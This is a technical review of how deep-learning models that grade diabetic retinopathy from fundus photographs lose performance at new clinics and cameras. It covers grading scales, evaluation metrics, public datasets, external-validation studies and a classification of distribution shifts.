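# Domain generalisation and test-time adaptation for retinal diagnostic models at unseen clinical sites

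## Fundus photographs, retinopathy grades and unseen clinical sites

Diabetic retinopathy is a disease of the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The International Council of Ophthalmology's *ICO Guidelines for Diabetic Eye Care* (2017) cite a meta-analysis of studies from the United States, Australia, Europe and Asia that found retinopathy in 34.6% of people with diabetes and a sight-threatening form in 10.2%. Even advanced disease may cause no symptoms, so health services regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer anyone with serious changes to an eye specialist.

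Deep-learning models can grade these photographs. They learn from images that specialists have graded, usually from a handful of hospitals, and they often do worse at sites that were not included in their training data. A site is a clinic, hospital or screening programme with its own cameras, staff and patients. Researchers have tried two broad remedies. Domain generalisation changes the original training so that the model will work on data from new sites. Test-time adaptation changes the model, the image or the prediction during use, and relies only on unlabelled photographs from the new site.

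### What the camera records

A fundus photograph is a colour photograph of the back of the eye. It shows the retina and its vessels, the optic disc (the pale circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the macula (the area used for sharp central vision). The fovea is the centre of the macula.

An ordinary fundus photograph covers only part of the retina. Most screening cameras have a field of view of 45 to 50 degrees, which Luo, Liu and colleagues, in *MVCINN*, put at about 13% of the retinal field, so what a photograph shows depends on where the operator points the camera. A view is a photograph centred on a particular field, such as the macula or the disc, and two views of one eye show partly different areas of the retina. Flipping or recolouring a photograph produces an augmented copy, which shows no new retina.

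Some fundus cameras work through an undilated pupil, and others need drops to dilate it. Cameras also differ in colour rendering, sharpness and resolution. A Kowa camera in an Indian clinic produced images of 4,288 by 2,848 pixels, while the French Messidor collection has images in three sizes, the smallest 1,440 by 960. Luo and colleagues discard much of this detail by shrinking every image to 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, about nineteen pixels across the Kowa image become one. The earliest sign of retinopathy is a tiny red dot, so input size can matter as much as the camera.

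### The grades

The labels usually come from the five-grade International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale. The lesions in the table come from the International Council of Ophthalmology's guidelines.

| Grade | Name | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No apparent retinopathy | No abnormalities |
| 1 | Mild non-proliferative | Microaneurysms only (small bulges in capillary walls, visible as red dots) |
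| 2 | Moderate non-proliferative | Microaneurysms plus other signs, such as haemorrhages, hard exudates (fat deposits) or cotton-wool spots (pale patches of retina short of blood), but less than grade 3 |
| 3 | Severe non-proliferative | Any of: 20 or more haemorrhages in each of four quadrants; definite beading of the veins in two quadrants; abnormal small vessels within the retina in one quadrant |
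| 4 | Proliferative | Growth of new vessels, or bleeding into or just in front of the retina's inner surface |

Clinicians call the grade 3 criteria the 4:2:1 rule, after the number of quadrants for each sign. In *Classification of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, Wu, Fernandez-Loaiza and colleagues (2013) call grade 3 the key level to identify because, without laser treatment, half of patients with type 2 diabetes who reach it develop high-risk features.

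The scale deliberately simplifies the 13-level system used in research trials, in which graders compared stereo photographs of seven retinal fields with standard pictures. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema Disease Severity Scales* (2002), the vast majority of physicians who managed diabetic patients did not use the longer system. An international workshop agreed on the shorter scale in April 2002 so that doctors in different specialties could communicate about a patient. The scale assumes that a doctor examines the retina through a dilated pupil. It was not designed for a computer grading a single macula-centred photograph, which may not show all four quadrants well enough to apply the grade 3 rule.

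National programmes define retinopathy grades differently from the international scale. Cleland (2023), in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, compares the international grades with the Scottish and English ones. The English protocol has three levels of disease, while the international scale has four. The Scottish protocol also has four, but its third level requires only four or more blot haemorrhages in both the upper and lower halves of the retina. An eye with five in each half and nothing worse would therefore reach the Scottish level that Cleland matches to international "severe", but would be graded "moderate" on the international scale itself. A model trained on one programme's grades can thus disagree with graders in another programme even if it identifies every lesion correctly.

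Diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, has a separate scale because it can occur at any grade of retinopathy. It is hard to judge from a flat photograph because it is defined by retinal thickness.

### Referable and ungradable eyes

Referable retinopathy is retinopathy severe enough to send the patient to a specialist. In most machine-learning papers that means grade 2 or above, which matches the International Council of Ophthalmology's advice. Some definitions add macular oedema. Working services can also depart from this simple cut-off. The NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme's *Grading definitions for referable disease* divides the English pre-proliferative level, R2, into a higher-risk group that always goes to hospital and a lower-risk group that screeners may keep under photographic surveillance. Two studies of "referable" disease may therefore have measured different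 sets of conditions or levels of severity.

An image is ungradable when blur, poor lighting, a small pupil or a cloudy lens hides so much of the retina that a grader cannot assign a reliable grade. The International Council of Ophthalmology tells screeners to refer patients whose retinas they cannot examine, so a study that discards ungradable images leaves out some of the programme's referrals, and probably the eyes that are hardest to grade.

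### How the classifier reaches a grade

Most grading models have two parts. The backbone is a large neural network that turns the photograph $x$ into a feature vector $z$, a list of numbers summarising what the network has found. Che, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalizable Diabetic Retinopathy Grading in Unseen Domains*, use ResNet-50, a common convolutional network whose feature vector has 2,048 entries. The second part is a linear head, a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that convert the features into one score per grade, $a = Wz + b$. The softmax function then makes the five scores into probabilities that add up to one:

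$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{4} e^{a_j}}$$

Plain training adjusts all these parameters to minimise the average error on the pooled source images, typically the mean of $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true grade. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it is the baseline that any specialised method must outperform.

A clinic can take the grade with the highest probability as the model's output, or it can add the probabilities of grades 2, 3 and 4 and refer the patient if the sum exceeds a decision threshold. If the probabilities of grades 0 to 4 are 0.30, 0.25, 0.28, 0.12 and 0.05, the most likely grade is 0, but the probability of referable disease is 0.45, so a clinic with a threshold of 0.40 would refer the patient. Moving the threshold changes which patients are referred without changing the network.

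Batch normalisation needs a closer look because many adaptation methods act on it. It is a layer, repeated throughout networks such as ResNet-50, that rescales each internal signal $h$:

$$\hat{h} = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the signal over the current batch of images. The network also keeps running averages of both, which describe the source cameras, and in ordinary use it applies these to every new photograph. If a new camera makes images darker or yellower, the signals are no longer centred on the stored mean, and every later layer receives distorted input. An obvious fix is to recompute the statistics from the new site's images. Vision transformers, the other common family of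 backbones, mostly use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image separately and so has no stored source averages to replace.

### Domains, and what each setting allows

A domain is a set of images assumed to come from one probability distribution. The source domains supplied the training data, and the target domain is the unseen one where the model will be used. Domain shift is any difference between the source and target joint distributions of images $x$ and labels $y$, $P_S(x,y) \neq P_T(x,y)$. A new camera, a clinic with sicker patients or a programme whose graders follow different rules can cause it.

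Researchers nearly always treat one public dataset as one domain. This is convenient but a little crude, because a dataset may pool images from dozens of hospitals, and a single hospital may change its camera mid-year.

Methods for dealing with shift differ mainly in what data they need. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptive Diabetic Retinopathy Grading with Model Absence and Flowing Data*, compare them along these lines:

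| Setting | Starting material | Target images | Target labels | Time of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trained model | Collected in advance | Yes | Before use at the site |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled source images | None | None | Original training |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled source images | Collected in advance | None | Before use at the site |
| Source-free adaptation | Trained model | Collected in advance | None | Before use at the site |
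| Test-time adaptation | Trained model | As patients arrive | None | During use |

Each method in the table requires something different from a hospital. Fine-tuning requires local specialists to grade a set of images. Unsupervised domain adaptation requires source and target images to be in one place, which patient privacy may forbid. Source-free adaptation avoids this problem because only the trained model is shared, but the site must still store a collection of photographs before it can begin. Test-time adaptation doesn't require a stored collection. Su and colleagues alter the arriving photograph without even having access to the model that will grade it.

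Papers often report results from several settings in one table, although these results are not directly comparable. A source-free method may have processed the whole target collection before it grades the first eye, whereas a test-time method has processed only images from earlier patients. The fair baseline for both is the frozen model, which is the source-trained network with its parameters unchanged.

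### Measuring performance

For a yes-or-no question such as referral, sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it passes. Both depend on the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. With five grades, authors usually average several such comparisons. Because AUC depends only on ranking, it stays the same if a new camera lowers every score by the same amount, even though sensitivity at the clinic's fixed threshold falls.

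Accuracy is the share of images given exactly the right grade, so it can be high even when a model performs poorly on rare grades. The four-view model of Luo and colleagues reached 80.1% accuracy on its test set, but its sensitivity was 96.3% for grade 0 and 33.3% for grade 4, which marks the eyes in most urgent need of treatment. Macro F1 gives rare and common grades equal weight by averaging the F1 scores of the five grades. Each grade's score is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision (the share of the model's assignments to that grade that are correct) and $R$ is sensitivity.

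Neither measure cares how wrong a wrong grade is. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) does:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of images of true grade $i$ that the model placed in grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance from the row and column totals. An error of four grades is weighted sixteen times as heavily as an error of one. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

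An invented example with ten eyes per grade shows how much the measures can differ. Each cell gives model A's count, then model B's.

| True grade | Predicted 0 | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 | Predicted 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 / 7 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 2 / 0 | 8 / 7 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 7 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 7 / 7 | 0 / 0 |
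| 4 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 7 / 7 |

Model A grades 39 of 50 eyes correctly (78%), against 70% for model B, and its macro F1 is also higher, at 0.80 against 0.71. But all of A's errors are diseased eyes graded 0, including three with proliferative disease, while B's errors are never more than one grade off. QWK is 0.61 for A and 0.92 for B. With a referral threshold of grade 2, A detects 70% of the eyes that should be referred and B detects 90%, but B's specificity is lower, at 85% against 100%.

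A model can also have a high QWK and still miss many patients who need referral. A third model that graded every grade 2 eye as grade 1 and all other eyes correctly would have a QWK of 0.95, higher than either of the first two, but would miss a third of the patients who need referral. Anyone judging a screening model should ask for its sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the clinic will use, whatever else the paper reports.

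The disagreement also turns up in real results. In Su and colleagues' experiments, a frozen model trained on the APTOS dataset and tested on Messidor-2 had 60.9% accuracy and a QWK of 0.487. Another, trained on DeepDRiD and tested on APTOS, had only 43.4% accuracy but a QWK of 0.716. (QWK also depends on the mix of grades in the test set, so comparisons across targets are loose.)

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 eyes a referral probability of 0.8 and only 60 need referral, it is overconfident by 0.2. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of images in each bin. Calibration matters for adaptation because many methods rely on the model's most confident predictions.

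### The public datasets

Nearly all the research on this problem uses the same few datasets. The MFIDDR figures in the table come from the group that introduced the dataset and from *Learning to Fuse and Reconstruct Multi-View Graphs for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Most of the other figures come from papers that reused the data: *VR-FuseNet* (2025) for APTOS and Messidor-2, *DRStageNet* (2023) for IDRiD, *Grading and Anomaly Detection for Automated Retinal Image Analysis using Deep Learning* (2024) for DDR, and *Diabetic retinopathy image classification method based on GreenBen data augmentation* (2024) for DeepDRiD. These figures are a rough guide, but a validation study should check each dataset's own release notes. A dash in the table marks a detail to look up there.

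| Dataset | Country | Camera and field | Images | Views per eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS 2019 | India | – | 3,662 | One |
| Messidor-2 | France | – | 1,748, from 874 examinations | One, macula |
| IDRiD | India | Kowa VX-10 alpha, 50° | 516 | One, macula |
| DDR | China | 45° | 13,673 | One |
| DeepDRiD, regular images | China | – | 2,000, from 500 patients | Two, macula and disc |
| MFIDDR | – | Zeiss Visucam NM/FA, 45° | 34,452, from 8,613 eyes | Four |
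| EyePACS | United States | – | – | One |
| FGADR | – | – | – | – |
| RLDR | – | – | – | – |
| BRSET | Brazil | – | – | – |

Che and colleagues combined eight of these datasets, all but MFIDDR and BRSET, into a benchmark called GDRBench. Its main test, leave-one-domain-out, uses six datasets. A model is trained on five and tested on the sixth, and each dataset is left out in turn. EyePACS and DDR are used only in a harder test, which trains a model on a single dataset of at most a few thousand images and tests it on about a hundred thousand images from other places. The paper doesn't list the cameras used, so readers can't tell from a poor score alone whether the equipment, the patients or the graders were responsible.

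Dataset names can also be ambiguous. "Messidor" may mean the original 1,200 images, which have four retinopathy grades, or Messidor-2, which benchmark papers use with five grades. Several papers call DeepDRiD "DeepDR".

MFIDDR is the main resource for work on several views of one eye. It has four photographs of each eye, centred on the macula, the optic disc, and fields that touch the disc's upper and lower edges. Seven ophthalmologists graded each eye from the four views together, so any single photograph may lack the lesion that determined the grade. The standard test set contains 8,604 images but only 2,151 eyes, and the precision of a result depends on the number of eyes.

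## Measuring what a model loses at a new site or camera

The first step at a new site is to run the model on local photographs that specialists have graded, with its parameters, referral threshold and image preprocessing unchanged. Its score is then compared with its score on held-out images from its source. Results should be reported separately for each camera, because pooled results can hide poor performance on a camera that takes few of the pictures. Patients with ungradable photographs have to stay in the count.

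Image preparation is easy to get wrong. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on APTOS and tested it on Messidor-2, enhancing the contrast of both sets in the same way. When they skipped the enhancement for Messidor-2, the same network's QWK fell from 0.455 to 0.326. A hospital that made this mistake during installation might well attribute the loss to its camera.

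The treatment of ungradable photographs can matter even more. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have referable retinopathy. The photographs of 150 people, including 25 of those 100, are too poor to grade. Among the other 850, the model flags 69 of the 75 people with referable disease and 70 of the 775 without it. Its sensitivity and specificity then depend on what the clinic, or the study, does with the 150:

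| Ungradable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the analysis | 92% | 91% |
| Referred to a specialist | 94% | 78% |
| Sent home as healthy | 69% | 92% |

Only the second row describes a service that follows the International Council of Ophthalmology's advice, and that service refers 289 people, more than half of them because of a bad photograph. Several of the studies below report only the equivalent of the first row. The gap between the rows grows where good photographs are harder to take. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in the proportion of gradable images when screeners use handheld cameras on undilated pupils.

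### Retrospective tests on outside datasets

The easiest test uses photographs that others have already collected and graded. Boumeshed and colleagues' network detected 92.7% of images with referable retinopathy on APTOS, the source dataset, but only 35.0% on Messidor-2 with the same decision rule. Specificity rose slightly, from 93.9% to 96.6%, so anyone who checked only false alarms would have thought the model had improved.

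The AUC also fell, from 0.984 to 0.795, so the network ranked the new images less well, and changing the threshold could not recover all of the loss. When Boumeshed and colleagues used Messidor-2 labels to reset the cut-points between grades, QWK recovered only to 0.583. They also trained the network four times from different random starts, and QWK on Messidor-2 averaged 0.410, so one unlucky training run doesn't explain the result. However, graders of the two datasets followed different protocols, and some of the apparent loss may be disagreement between graders.

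A larger model trained on the same source lost less performance on a different target. Abidalkareem, Ibrahim and Zhuang (2026), in *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification*, combined five networks and tested them on EyePACS. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 78.4% and QWK from 0.928 to 0.809. But the researchers first removed 5,269 EyePACS images, 15.0% of the set, as ungradable. The 78.4% accuracy is also weaker than it looks, because assigning grade 0 (no retinopathy) to every image in the unfiltered set would be correct about 73.5% of the time.

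DeepDR, a system developed in Shanghai, seems to have lost much less performance at new sites. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed it from 466,247 photographs taken with Canon, Topcon and Zeiss cameras, as they report in *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum*. For referable disease, which they defined to include macular oedema, the AUC was 0.973 on local patients outside the training set, 0.970 in a Chinese national study of 23,186 patients, and 0.965 among 6,987 people over 65 in another Chinese screening project. Sensitivity stayed close to 94% in both outside groups, while specificity fell from 89.7% in the local patients to 88.3% in the national study and 86.0% in the screening project.

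The paper also reports an AUC of 0.946 for referable disease on EyePACS. However, every figure in that row, including the likelihood ratios, matches the row for macular oedema in local patients, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The AUCs for the individual EyePACS grades, from 0.932 to 0.961, are better evidence that the system works on American images.

A second uncertainty about DeepDR is that Dai and colleagues don't state which dataset they used to choose its thresholds. They used the Youden index, which picks the threshold where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. If they chose a new threshold for each outside group, the reported sensitivities and specificities are better than a clinic would get with the original threshold. This wouldn't affect the AUCs.

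An experiment with DeepDR shows why AUC is a poor substitute for sensitivity at a fixed threshold. The system checked photographs of 1,294 older people as staff took them, and rejected 1,487 of the first 5,176 images (28.7%). Staff retook each rejected picture, which left 8.2% of images below standard. For moderate retinopathy, AUC was higher on the retaken images than on the rejected ones (0.946 against 0.921), but sensitivity at the reported operating point was lower (79.1% against 91.6%).

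### Clinic use in Thailand

Retrospective tests start after someone has taken the photograph, so they leave out the conditions in which clinic staff work.

Thailand has been an important test site for Google's retinopathy system. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* explains why: the country had 1,500 ophthalmologists, only 200 of them retinal specialists, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics. They found that local conditions affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. In NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, Beede argues that developers should evaluate such a system in working clinics, and consult clinicians and patients, before deploying it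 widely.

This study examined how people used the system, so we can't get a sensitivity from it. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later measured sensitivity in 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its recommendation while the patient was there, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. For vision-threatening retinopathy, a more severe category than referable retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The specialists had almost the same specificity but a lower sensitivity, 84.8%.

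These are good results from working clinics, but they don't measure a loss because the study has no matching score from the system's source data. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues also excluded people already diagnosed with severe retinopathy or macular oedema, and people whose eyes staff could not photograph. Even so, the programme referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images or poor eyesight. A hospital planning its appointments needs this referral rate as much as the sensitivity.

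### Commercial systems on the same patients

A screening service choosing a system to buy will find the published scores hard to compare, because each manufacturer has usually tested its product on its own choice of patients. A head-to-head study addresses this by having every system grade the same photographs.

Direct comparisons of screening algorithms used to be rare. In 2021, Lee and colleagues compared seven algorithms on photographs of US veterans. That same year, Grzybowski and Brona counted only two published direct comparisons before their own, *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*.

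The English programme has since produced a much larger evaluation. In 2025 Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on about 1.2 million images from 202,886 consecutive screening visits in North East London (*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*). None of the manufacturers had trained on these images or had access to the human grades. The researchers counted an ungradable image or a technical failure as a positive result, because a person would have to look at it. The reference was the final human grade for the patient's worse eye.

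| Group of patients | Lowest of the eight systems | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Referable disease detected | 83.7% | 98.7% |
| Moderate to severe non-proliferative retinopathy detected | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Proliferative retinopathy detected | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Mild to moderate retinopathy with referable disease at the macula detected | 79.5% | 98.3% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 4.3% | 61.4% |

All eight systems detected nearly all of the most dangerous disease. They differed much more in how they graded the macula and healthy eyes. The lowest sensitivity for referable disease was just short of the 85% that the English programme expects of its human graders. One system flagged 61.4% of healthy patients, so it would save human graders little work, however sensitive it was. All eight had, or were about to get, European approval as medical devices, so a buyer could not use approval to tell them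 apart.

The false-positive rate also varied with patient characteristics such as age and ethnicity. Depending on the system, it differed by 0.5 to 44 percentage points between patient groups. A service that moved to a district with a different population could therefore have far more images for its graders to check, even if it kept the same cameras and software.

Because every system graded the same eyes, patients and cameras can't explain the differences between them. The study is strong evidence about which system would suit North East London, but weaker evidence about what any system would lose elsewhere, partly because Rudnicka and colleagues broke down the main results by patient group and pooled images from a range of cameras. The eight manufacturers that took part, out of 25 invited, may also be a favourable sample.

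### From Canon to Nikon

*From Canon to Nikon* (Tang, 2026) directly studied a change of camera, using BRSET, a Brazilian collection from 8,524 patients at three outpatient centres in São Paulo. About 65% of the photographs came from a Canon CR-2 and the rest from a Nikon NF5050. Only about 16% of the patients had diabetes, so this was a general eye-clinic population, not a diabetic screening one.

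Tang used RETFound-Green, a vision transformer already pretrained on 75,000 retinal photographs, as the backbone and did not retrain it. She trained five simple classifiers on its features from Canon images only, then tested them on Canon images from other patients and on the Nikon images. Five classifiers, twelve diagnostic tasks and four input sizes gave 240 comparisons. For each task, she then selected the classifier and input size with the best Canon score.

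The table shows some of those selections, with two alternatives from the appendix. Staging means assigning one of the five retinopathy grades. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Task and measure | Classifier and input width | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any retinopathy, AUC | Logistic regression, 672 pixels (selected) | 0.940 (0.916–0.963) | 0.946 (0.932–0.957) |
| Haemorrhage, AUC | Logistic regression, 672 pixels (selected) | 0.804 (0.670–0.891) | 0.569 (0.451–0.716) |
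| Haemorrhage, AUC | Random forest, 224 pixels | 0.785 (0.621–0.907) | 0.749 (0.670–0.806) |
| Staging, QWK | Boosted trees, 392 pixels (selected) | 0.692 (0.615–0.765) | 0.527 (0.478–0.577) |
| Staging, QWK | Support vector machine, 672 pixels | 0.662 (0.581–0.739) | 0.716 (0.671–0.760) |

The AUC in the first row held steady when the camera changed, but sensitivity at a threshold set on Canon images could still have fallen. Tang doesn't report that sensitivity, so the first row alone can't show that the change did no harm.

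The staging results are more troubling because choosing the classifier with the best score on the source camera, the Canon, led to one that transferred badly to the Nikon. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, had the best Canon score but lost 0.165 of QWK on the Nikon. The support vector machine, which separates classes with as wide a margin as possible, scored slightly lower than the trees on the Canon but much higher on the Nikon. The two classifiers' confidence intervals overlap so much on Canon images that the difference could easily be chance, but they are far apart on Nikon images.

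This doesn't show that the support vector machine works better on Nikon photographs than on Canon ones, because its two intervals also overlap and the Nikon patients may have been easier to grade. Several candidate models are worth keeping until some images from the new camera have been graded. Increasing the input resolution can't be relied on to help either. As Tang enlarged the input from 224 to 952 pixels, the boosted trees' QWK on the Nikon fell from 0.580 to 0.292.

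The haemorrhage result is less certain than the size of the drop suggests. Tang describes the drop as consistent, with non-overlapping intervals, but the intervals for the selected classifier overlap, and a random forest lost very little. The evidence is stronger for hypertensive retinopathy (retinal damage from high blood pressure), where the AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.690 and the intervals are clearly separate.

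Image quality also differed between the cameras, with specialists judging 18.6% of Nikon photographs inadequate, compared with 8.8% of Canon ones. Nearly all of the difference came from the image field (the part of the retina in the picture), which was inadequate in 15.8% of Nikon images and 4.8% of Canon images. Focus was slightly better in the Nikon images. The operator or the patient may cause a badly placed field as easily as the lens, and Tang acknowledges that the dataset cannot separate the effect of the camera from that of image quality.

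### Cameras that seemed to make little difference

VeriSee, a Taiwanese system, kept most of its accuracy on new cameras. Its developers trained it on EyePACS and on local photographs from a Canon CR-2. Tsai, Hsieh and colleagues tested it on two Topcon camera series and one Kowa series in *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022). In an earlier trial with the Canon, its sensitivity for referable retinopathy was 95.0% and its specificity was 89.9%.

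| Camera series | Images | Sensitivity, referable | Specificity, referable | Specificity, any retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon TRC-NW400 | 477 | 89.4% | 94.2% | 61.7% |
| Topcon TRC-NW8 | 459 | 94.7% | 90.4% | 73.9% |
| Kowa nonmyd 8 | 471 | 95.7% | 89.3% | 56.9% |

Tsai and colleagues, some of whom worked for the manufacturer, found no significant difference between the cameras for referable disease. This is encouraging, but the confidence interval for sensitivity on the NW400 runs from 80.6% to 98.2%, so a considerable loss remains possible. The width of that interval implies that only about 47 of the NW400's images, or 10%, were referable. The same calculation gives about 117 for the Kowa, or 25%, so the clinics probably saw different kinds of patients.

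The study also reports that VeriSee could grade 100% of the images. However, an ophthalmologist had already removed the ungradable ones, and the researchers had kept only photographs that showed both the disc and the fovea. The figure therefore does not estimate how many patients at a new clinic would get a result.

Specificity for any retinopathy was poor on all three cameras, mainly because VeriSee classified healthy eyes as having mild disease. Tsai and colleagues suggest that it may have misclassified small camera artefacts as microaneurysms. Referral decisions were less affected because referable disease involves more extensive lesions. A clinic that wants to find the earliest disease would need a separate test.

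Another apparently reassuring study is hard to interpret because it included few diseased cases. In *Validating automated eye disease screening AI algorithm in community and in-hospital scenarios*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested a system called AI-100 on four cameras at a Beijing hospital event. Its AUC for referable retinopathy ranged from 0.906 to 1.000, compared with 0.818 to 0.952 for a plain ResNet trained on the same data. Each camera's images included between three and ten referable cases. The ResNet's AUC was only 0.822 on the Canon, although nearly 13,000 of its training images came from the same camera model. This may be noise, since only four of the Canon test images showed disease.

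### Separating the camera from everything else

The systems that transferred well mostly had broad training data and an easier task. DeepDR was trained on hundreds of thousands of photographs from three makes of camera, and VeriSee on a large American collection as well as local images. Tang's classifiers were trained on images from one camera. But variety alone is not enough. Boumeshed and colleagues' network was trained on APTOS, which also comes from several clinics and cameras, yet it failed on Messidor-2. It had only 2,930 training images. No study here changes the amount of data, its variety and the type of model separately, so the effect of each remains uncertain.

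The question matters because a model can decide whether an eye needs referral without getting its exact grade right. The exclusions matter too, since VeriSee's good results apply to photographs that had already passed a human check. And most of the comparisons change several things at once:

| Comparison | Same eyes on both sides? | What else may differ | Ungradable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS to Messidor-2 | No | Country, camera, grading protocol | None in the Messidor-2 labels |
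| APTOS to EyePACS | No | Country, camera, mix of grades | 15.0% removed from EyePACS |
| Canon to Nikon | No | Patients, image quality | 8.8% and 18.6% inadequate |
| VeriSee on three cameras | No | Clinic, patients | Removed beforehand |
| Eight systems in London | Yes | The system, by design | Counted as positive |

The cleanest way to isolate a camera is to photograph the same eyes with both. Han and colleagues did this at a second event, where 134 employees of the technology company Baidu sat for two cameras on the same day, giving 267 pairs of images. For each pair they compared the model's two scores, and they summarised the disagreement as a mean absolute difference:

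$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| p_{i}^{A} - p_{i}^{B} \right|$$

Here $p_i^A$ and $p_i^B$ are the scores for eye $i$ on cameras A and B, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The patients and true grades are the same for both cameras, so they can't explain a difference in scores. The order of the photographs still could, because the first camera's flash can shrink the pupil before the second photograph.

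None of the 134 employees had referable disease, so their photographs could reveal false alarms but no missed cases. A hospital that is replacing its camera could check for both by photographing patients from its retinopathy clinic with the old and new cameras before it retires the old one. It should also count how many eyes cross the referral threshold in each direction, because a small average difference can still change the decision for patients near the threshold.

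## Finding out what has changed at the new site

A lower score at a new site may be due to the camera, the patients or the graders, and each cause needs a different remedy. For example, matching the colours of two cameras won't help if the local graders follow different rules.

The joint distribution of images $x$ and grades $y$ at any site factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

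The joint distribution of photographs $x$ and grades $y$ equals both $P(y)P(x\mid y)$ and $P(x)P(y\mid x)$. The first product combines how common each grade is with how photographs of that grade look. The second combines how often each kind of photograph turns up with the chance that it has a given grade. A classifier learns an approximation of $P(y\mid x)$ from the source data. It makes more errors at a new site if the right grade for a given photograph has changed, if the site has more borderline eyes, or if its photographs are unlike those in the training set, because the approximation is poor for unfamiliar photographs.

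### Five kinds of shift

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add a third variable, $z$, for the patient's real anatomy. The photograph is an imperfect record of $z$, so a new camera can change $x$ while the retina stays the same. How the label fits in depends on where it came from. Their test is to ask whether digitally editing the image could have changed the label. If someone erased the haemorrhages from a fundus photograph, a grader working from it would give a lower grade, so the image causes the label. A diagnosis from a separate examination would not change, because there the disease causes the image. The two cases factor differently:

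$$\text{label from the photograph: } P(z)\,P(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid x)$$

$$\text{label from a separate examination: } P(y)\,P(z\mid y)\,P(x\mid z)$$

Each factor can change on its own, which gives five kinds of shift. The table uses Castro and colleagues' names for these shifts and adds retinal examples.

| Shift | What changes | Retinal example | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | $P(x\mid z)$ | A clinic replaces its Canon camera with a Nikon | Colour, sharpness or field differs, even for the same eyes | Match the preprocessing and colours, train on more varied images, or adapt to the new ones |
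| Population | $P(z)$ | Patients are older and more of them have cataracts | Age, ethnicity or other eye diseases differ in the patient records | Give similar source patients more weight, or collect images if the source had none |
| Prevalence | $P(y)$ | A model from a hospital clinic moves to community screening | The mix of predicted grades changes, but eyes of the same grade look the same | Correct the probabilities and review the threshold |
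| Manifestation (how disease presents) | $P(z\mid y)$ | Grade 3 eyes mostly have haemorrhages at one site and beaded veins at another | Lesions differ within a grade, which only graded images can show | Grade local images and retrain |
| Annotation (grading practice) | $P(y\mid x)$ | Local graders follow the Scottish rules and the training graders followed the international ones | Two groups of graders disagree about the same photographs | Agree on one protocol and regrade a sample |

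Population shift is the mildest of the five in theory, because a good model of $P(y\mid x)$ stays valid if the source data included similar patients. Castro and colleagues see no general way to correct manifestation or annotation shift without strong assumptions about what changed. One remedy for acquisition shift is to train on photographs with simulated camera faults, as Che and colleagues do in their method GDRNet.

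Researchers can also create a shift by choosing which images to keep. Discarding blurred photographs has much the same effect as using a better camera, and balancing the number of images per grade changes the prevalence of each grade.

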